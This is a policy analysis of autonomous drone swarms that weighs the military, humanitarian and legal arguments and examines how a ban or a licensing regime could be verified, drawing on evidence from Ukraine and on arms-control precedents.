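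Large attacks also overwhelm defences less reliably than the saturation argument implies. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that the share of drones that hit fell to 5 per cent in some large raids deep into the country, but reached 40 to 50 per cent in attacks by 100 to 200 drones a day. At those rates, 150 drones would produce at least twice as many hits as 600. Distance explains part of the difference, because defenders have longer to shoot at drones that fly farther. Shaheds generally follow assigned routes, so a swarm that reacted to the defences might do better.

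### Numbers, cost and deterrence

CSIS found that Ukraine's armed forces want to replace soldiers with machines because Russia has far more soldiers. At the CSIS hit rates, a crew needs on average five to ten drones for each hit without autonomous guidance and fewer than two with it. At Jajcay's figure of $500 a sortie, a hit costs $2,500 to $5,000 without guidance and about $750 to $860 with a $100 guidance module on each drone. Operators can also learn to use the autonomous features in a day or less, whereas a basic drone pilot course takes about five weeks.

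A force gets these savings even when people choose the targets. Letting software choose them also removes the need for people to examine each target, a saving that grows with the size of the force.

American planners have the same idea for a war over Taiwan. China could mass ships, missiles and troops close to the island, while many American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to offset China's numbers. The next year Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the region, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape", with drones holding up an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. If Chinese leaders expected that, they might not invade. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to support regional headquarters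 such as Pacific Command, according to Ryan.

This is a serious argument against a total ban. It is much weaker against licensing, because the United States would design and buy these swarms in peacetime, when it has time for trials. A stockpiled swarm that is licensed deters as well as an unlicensed one, and perhaps better if the trials show that it works.

The strait is also more complicated than open sea with only warships in it, because merchant ships use it heavily and China has rehearsed landings with civilian ferries. A swarm that could attack only warships would let troop-carrying ferries through, while one that also attacked ferries might sink a boat full of passengers. A person would have to decide which ferries were lawful targets, or the commander would have to accept that some troops would land.

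Evidence from Ukraine on whether cheap drones can make up for a smaller force is mixed. *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) cites research by RUSI, a British defence institute, which found that Ukraine has to launch 100 to 150 long-range drones, at up to $80,000 each, to get about ten through to a defended target. At the top price, such a strike costs $8 million to $12 million and may do negligible damage. Jajcay notes that a mortar shell costs less than $100 and that most of the team's sorties struck targets another weapon had already hit.

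RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* argues that relying heavily on massed drones is dangerous for NATO, partly because Ukraine was slowly losing ground despite its skill with them. By June 2026, however, Ukraine was regaining more ground than it lost for the first time since 2023, according to an Institute for the Study of War analysis cited by InternetUA. Barros credits Ukraine's drones with pushing Russian supply lines further back. The case for massed drones is therefore stronger than it was a year earlier, though other causes may have contributed to Ukraine's gains.

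Large numbers of drones also favour whichever side can produce more. Russia made about two million small attack drones in 2025 and Ukraine nearly three million, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Both import most of their fibre-optic cable from China, and CSIS reports that China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. If the United States tried to outproduce China, it would be competing with the country that controls much of the supply. A limit that bound both countries might serve the United States better.

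### Whether machines would spare more civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot out of fear. It does not act out of anger or revenge, and it may combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. His standard is whether machines can do better than people, who often behave badly in war.

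*Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), by the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, argues that if machines may one day distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, a ban could lead to the deaths of people the technology would have saved. The United States made a similar case to the Geneva expert group in 2018, listing self-deactivating munitions and more accurate engagement among the benefits. Russia told states in September 2026 that it already saw "big advantages" in reducing harm, according to the United Nations transcript.

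The Ukrainian hit rates do not test this claim. They measure whether a drone reached the object it was aimed at, even if that object was an ambulance. None of the figures in the table compares civilian deaths with and without autonomy. CSIS describes a Ukrainian module, ZIR, that can tell civilian cars and minivans from tanks. This is useful, but the module does not identify who is inside. Wood and colleagues calculate that the 800,000 images used to train a South Korean anti-tank missile amount to less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough.

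Even if software makes fewer errors per strike, civilians may not be safer, because autonomy could make attacks cheaper and lead an army to carry out more of them. If pilots pick the wrong target in 2 per cent of strikes and software does so in 1 per cent, 100 piloted strikes would produce two errors and 300 autonomous strikes would produce three.

Some of the promised benefits don't require autonomous weapons. Under the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, AI is expected to confirm that data from several sources agree. Targeting experts also suggest automatic checks against public maps, with people reviewing any anomaly, according to NDTV. The report mentions a 2026 strike on a school beside an Iranian naval base that killed an estimated 120 children. A warning that a building might be a school helps only if somebody has time to read it, so these checks are a reason to keep people in the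 process.

Russian attacks on civilians in southern Ukraine are evidence for both sides. Russian drone crews have hit civilians so often, even though they can see their targets, that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry found that it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Arkin's supporters can argue that a drone programmed to attack only tanks would not hunt a cyclist. But a commander who wants to kill cyclists can change the program, so the humanitarian benefit depends on independent checks like those a licence would require. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until the machines meet a high enough standard.

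### Existing law and unequal restraint

Governments that oppose new rules say the existing law of war is sufficient. On this view, it is already unlawful to use a swarm in a town if it can't distinguish civilians, and militaries should be free to use one that can. Anderson and Waxman add that autonomy will develop gradually, so any line drawn in a treaty would be arbitrary and soon out of date. India also fears that a new framework could stigmatise the technology and impede legitimate research.

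The premise is correct, but existing law mostly specifies the result commanders must achieve, not how many trials a swarm needs, how many drones one person may supervise or what the drones must do when they lose contact. Austria warned states in September that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. States have added specific rules to general ones before. Indiscriminate attacks were already illegal when most countries agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The worry that limits will become outdated is better founded, and it is a reason to prefer licence conditions, which an authority can revise, to technical limits fixed in a treaty.

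The last objection is that only law-abiding states would obey. If one army waits for approval and its enemy does not, the careful army may lose, leaving civilians under the control of the less scrupulous side. Fedorov has said that Ukraine must field AI-powered drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. Even if inspectors couldn't catch violators, how much a compliant army gave up would depend on the rule. It would lose a great deal if it could never let software pick out a tank, but far less if it had to test its swarms and keep them from targeting people.

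Some restraint also has military benefits, because a swarm that misidentifies targets can kill the army's own troops and waste its drones. Ukraine was fighting for survival when it put seven companies through the same trial and withheld its recommendation from one. A treaty could also allow for the risk that some states break it while others comply. When states joined the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons in war, many reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy broke it. A similar clause for swarms would keep states from being bound by limits their enemy ignores. It should release them only from limits on autonomy and numbers, since an enemy's violations never make it lawful to attack civilians indiscriminately.

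## Whether a prohibition could be enforced

A clause that frees states from a limit once an enemy breaks it is useful only if they can detect the violation. This is hard with autonomous swarms because the same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, compare changing modes to throwing a switch. An inspector could count 100 drones in a hangar without learning whether they need a person's approval to attack.

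Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone can't attack autonomously, because armies would consider an inspection of its software far too intrusive and a unit could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Other arms treaties rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds no equivalent for AI.

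A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already had armed drones by Altmann's 2024 count, and he did not expect them to give the weapons up soon. Inspection also works poorly for small drones, since a soldier can strap a grenade to a camera drone in minutes.

### Logs of human approval

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking after an attack whether a person ordered it. Their scheme has four steps:

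1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the order to strike, and the identities of the operator and commander. The army keeps this recording.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the recording and stores this code with the time of the order.
3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the drone, which also logs when the weapon fired. The order has to be earlier than the shot.
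4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes. Months later, they can ask for the recording of a particular strike and check that it still produces the same code.

Altmann says the variant for drones that destroy themselves in the attack still needs work.

The delay protects military secrets. Fear of exposing them is one reason arms treaties are rare, according to research by Coe and Vaynman summarised in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Gubrud and Altmann say a thief who stole the codes would get only gibberish, which is slightly too optimistic because the times would show when each console was busy. The times would also help inspectors. If one console ordered 60 strikes in a minute, inspectors could see without any video that its operator had an average of one second for each.

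Suppose an army records 1,000 strikes, 50 of which had no genuine approval. If inspectors ask for 50 recordings at random and can recognise a false one, they have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But they cannot find strikes by unregistered drones this way, because those drones produce no codes. The logs are therefore more useful for clearing an army of a false accusation than for catching one that hides its violations.

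Even a genuine log proves only that someone gave the order, not that they thought about it. The scheme also depends on a person ordering every attack. If a treaty accepted operating limits set before launch as human control, inspectors would have to check which limits the crew loaded and whether the drones kept to them. If jamming cut a drone's link just after a person approved its target, the drone might never receive the code, and a lawful strike would look like a violation. To prevent this, the station would have to send the code before the drone entered the jammed area.

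### Operators, trials and visible limits

Inspectors can also count control stations. By the earlier staffing figures, 100 drones that strike within a minute need at least 17 reviewers if each review takes ten seconds. With only five consoles, reviewers would have three seconds per strike. Altmann suggests looking for the same mismatch in battle, such as a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly direct.

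Such a mismatch justifies an investigation but proves little. The unit may have more consoles elsewhere, and one operator can approve a whole column of vehicles at once. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that drones on pre-programmed routes can resemble a swarm too large for people to control. Drones that change their behaviour in response to events, or react faster than a person could, are stronger evidence of autonomy.

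Inspectors can test a declared swarm by withholding approval to attack and seeing whether the drones attack anyway. If the drones do, the swarm is autonomous, but if they don't, the inspectors know only that this version of the software waits for approval in the mode tested.

Gubrud and Altmann are more hopeful about detecting the developer's own trials, because a militarily powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing that would be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they call for routine inspections of the places where remotely operated weapons are developed, tested and stored, backed by national intelligence. But a war gives developers somewhere to test without inspectors. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Crude systems also need much less testing, and Kallenborn notes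 that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

A treaty could limit things inspectors can measure, such as payload or the number of armed drones. A cap on small drones would be hard to check because Ukraine alone makes millions a year and a warehouse can hide thousands. Large drones and launch vehicles are easier to count. A treaty could also require every armed drone to carry a receiver for recall orders. Inspectors could see that a drone with neither an antenna nor a control cable breaks this rule, but they would have to test a drone to learn whether its software responds to a recall order.

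### Evidence from wreckage

The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 left unusually good evidence. Besides the Nvidia computer, investigators found that the drone and others like it had cameras but no antennas. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer was unencrypted, so experts could see stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it would attack. Kallenborn considers a drone's inability to receive orders strong evidence that it operated autonomously.

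The case still has gaps. The findings come from Ukraine, and Meduza notes that the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching its target, so its final choice of target is partly inferred from its training. The evidence also does not establish that the six drones were a swarm. They may have coordinated by camera or just flown at the same time.

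Individual parts can mislead investigators. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says Ukrainian intelligence listed an Intel wireless adapter among the components of Russia's V2U. Bondar, however, reports that technicians found no radio an operator could use. A short-range adapter might be used only to load a mission before take-off. Kallenborn thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous. That is reasonable for drones that recognise objects by camera, but a Harpy can home in on a radar without such a chip.

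Investigators often have less evidence to examine. A United Nations report alleged in March 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used it that way but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. The drone itself could be consistent with either account. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), attribution will probably become harder as weapons rely less on data links. Encryption can make much of the remaining evidence unreadable, and self-destruct charges can destroy it.

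### Locks that block an attack

A lock is meant to prevent an unapproved attack rather than prove it later. For example, according to Verbruggen, the American Aegis naval weapon system cannot fire a missile until a person inserts a physical key.

The effectiveness of a safety restriction can depend heavily on where it is enforced. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle, and let compromised software steer a drone at a building. The drone hit the building in all ten runs when that software was responsible for obeying the safety system's veto, but stopped about six metres short in all ten when a separate gate controlled which commands reached the autopilot.

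That gate checked for physical danger but not for human approval. In another test, the researchers forged a mission order that bypassed the approval step. The coordination software accepted the order and sent a drone, and only the safety system kept the drone from hitting a building. A lock that requires human approval should therefore also be separate from the mission software, perhaps on the circuit that arms the warhead.

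Such a lock can protect an army from hackers and faulty software, but it gives a rival little assurance, because the army owns the drone and can remove the lock. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure devices on AI chips might one day verify how a drone makes decisions. It also notes that a state could stop the verification at any time. The arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind if the other withdrew.

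### Export licences

Export licences let governments act before a weapon reaches its user. The US Munitions List covers flight controllers with swarming capability, so an American company needs a licence to sell them abroad. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among about 35 states, has a strictest category for missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, which excludes the small drones most likely to fly in swarms. The regime also lists some drones with spray tanks of more than 20 litres, because they could spread chemical agents. It can therefore cover a farm drone without covering three quadcopters used to bomb a trench.

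China's export controls matter more for small drones because so many of the parts come from China. Since September 2023 China has required licences to export certain drones, engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment, and has forbidden companies to knowingly export other civilian drones for military use. The results depend on how strictly officials apply the rules and to whom. The Insider reports that, according to Ukrainian authorities, about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

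Ordinary parts are especially hard to control. The Nvidia module in the Zaporizhzhia drones is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia but says it can't track every device that resellers pass on. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian cruise missile with markings that dated it to March 2025, long after the West had restricted such exports.

Software is even harder to stop at a border. Borghoff and colleagues built their simulated swarm on one ordinary workstation with PX4, a free autopilot program, and the project began as a bachelor's thesis. But simulating a swarm is far easier than building one that works under jamming, so licences are most useful for complete swarms, combat-tested coordination software and radios that resist jamming. They can delay a buyer and raise the price, but they will not keep a capable state from building its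 own swarm.

### Why some bans have held

Several weapons bans have lasted with little or no inspection:

| Rule | What it forbids | Outside checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules of the 1930s | Sinking merchant ships without first making the crew safe | None | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Making and keeping them | No formal verification | The Soviet Union secretly ran a large programme |
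| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | First use in war, then also possession | International inspectors since 1997 | Mostly held; Syria used them repeatedly |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | None | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | States' own reports and monitoring by campaigners | Held among most members, but some have left |

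*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that a weapon's military value matters most to whether a ban holds. States keep nuclear weapons, though they are more horrible than gas, because they are more decisive. Gas has some value because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, but for most states the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation outweigh that. Armies lose little from the ban on blinding lasers because they may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

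A clear rule also helps. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans usually lasted longer than rules that allowed a weapon only in some circumstances. Restraint in submarine warfare, for example, broke down because crews could rarely follow the rules without endangering themselves. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference.

The record on biological weapons suggests that stigma and a clear line are not enough on their own, because a government that expects to keep its programme secret may cheat anyway. The chemical weapons treaty has much stronger checks. Its inspectors visit declared sites, take samples and compare trade records, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but none had taken place by 2021, according to a source cited in *Verifying International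 Agreements on AI* (2025). Unlike a chemical weapon, an autonomous mode leaves no residue for inspectors to sample once someone deletes it.

Landmines are the closest precedent for a cheap weapon that many armies find useful. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 mine ban treaty. Campaigners monitor compliance so thoroughly that Gubrud and Altmann call their work the treaty's de facto verification system. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. There was no cheating for monitors to detect, and stigma mattered less to these states once they feared invasion. The treaty requires six months' notice and bars a state from leaving while it is at war, and a treaty on swarms could copy both rules.

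A total ban on autonomous swarms would be hard to maintain because they have great military value and many states can build them. Requiring a degree of human control has the same weakness as the submarine rules, because a crew would have the strongest reason to break the requirement when under fire. The requirement would permit a swarm while its communications link works but forbid the same swarm once a jammer cuts the link. A ban on swarms that select people as targets has a better chance of holding because the line is clearer, the stigma is stronger, and an army could still attack soldiers whom a person had chosen.

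Scharre and Lamberth advise that early bans on new weapons should focus on a weapon's intended purpose, because technical details soon become outdated. The Geneva expert group focused on capability instead. If most armed drones eventually have an autonomous mode, possession will be weak evidence of a state's conduct, and enforcement will have to concentrate on use.

### States that license themselves

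Most enforcement would fall to the state that owns the swarm. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting possible violations of the law of war, but did not provide for outside inspectors. A defence ministry would therefore investigate its own strikes, often carried out with weapons it had approved.

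Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to punish violations and to make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting them. Their glass boxes could help even without a treaty. The army would keep its recordings, while a court or a parliamentary auditor held the codes, so officers could not alter the record after a bad strike without being detected. The auditor would need access to classified recordings and the power to suspend a licence, or the codes would achieve little. Altmann also suggests that states could build trust before any treaty by giving their codes to an intermediary both sides accept.

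Complicated conditions are easier to enforce in peacetime. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on detailed limits partly because their treaties covered building and deploying weapons, not fighting with them. Domestic licensing will likewise restrain what an army buys more reliably than how it fights, because an authority can refuse to buy a swarm that failed its trials but has much less influence over an officer who changes the settings during a battle.

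### Armed groups

Armed groups won't apply for licences or admit inspectors. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to such groups and to criminals unless states prohibit them. Criminals who ignore laws against murder would also ignore a prohibition, but it could still reduce the number of finished weapons that states make, sell or lose. It could also let police arrest someone for building a weapon before it is used in an attack.

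Police would have more success watching explosives than computers or flight software. Thousands of people have legitimate reasons to buy a camera drone and a small Nvidia module, but few have a lawful reason to own 50 warheads. Most countries already license explosives, so this control needs no new definition of autonomy and also covers piloted drones. It works badly where a group controls territory or is supplied by a government. In the latter case, investigators have to trace recovered parts back to that government, and other states have to be willing to punish it.
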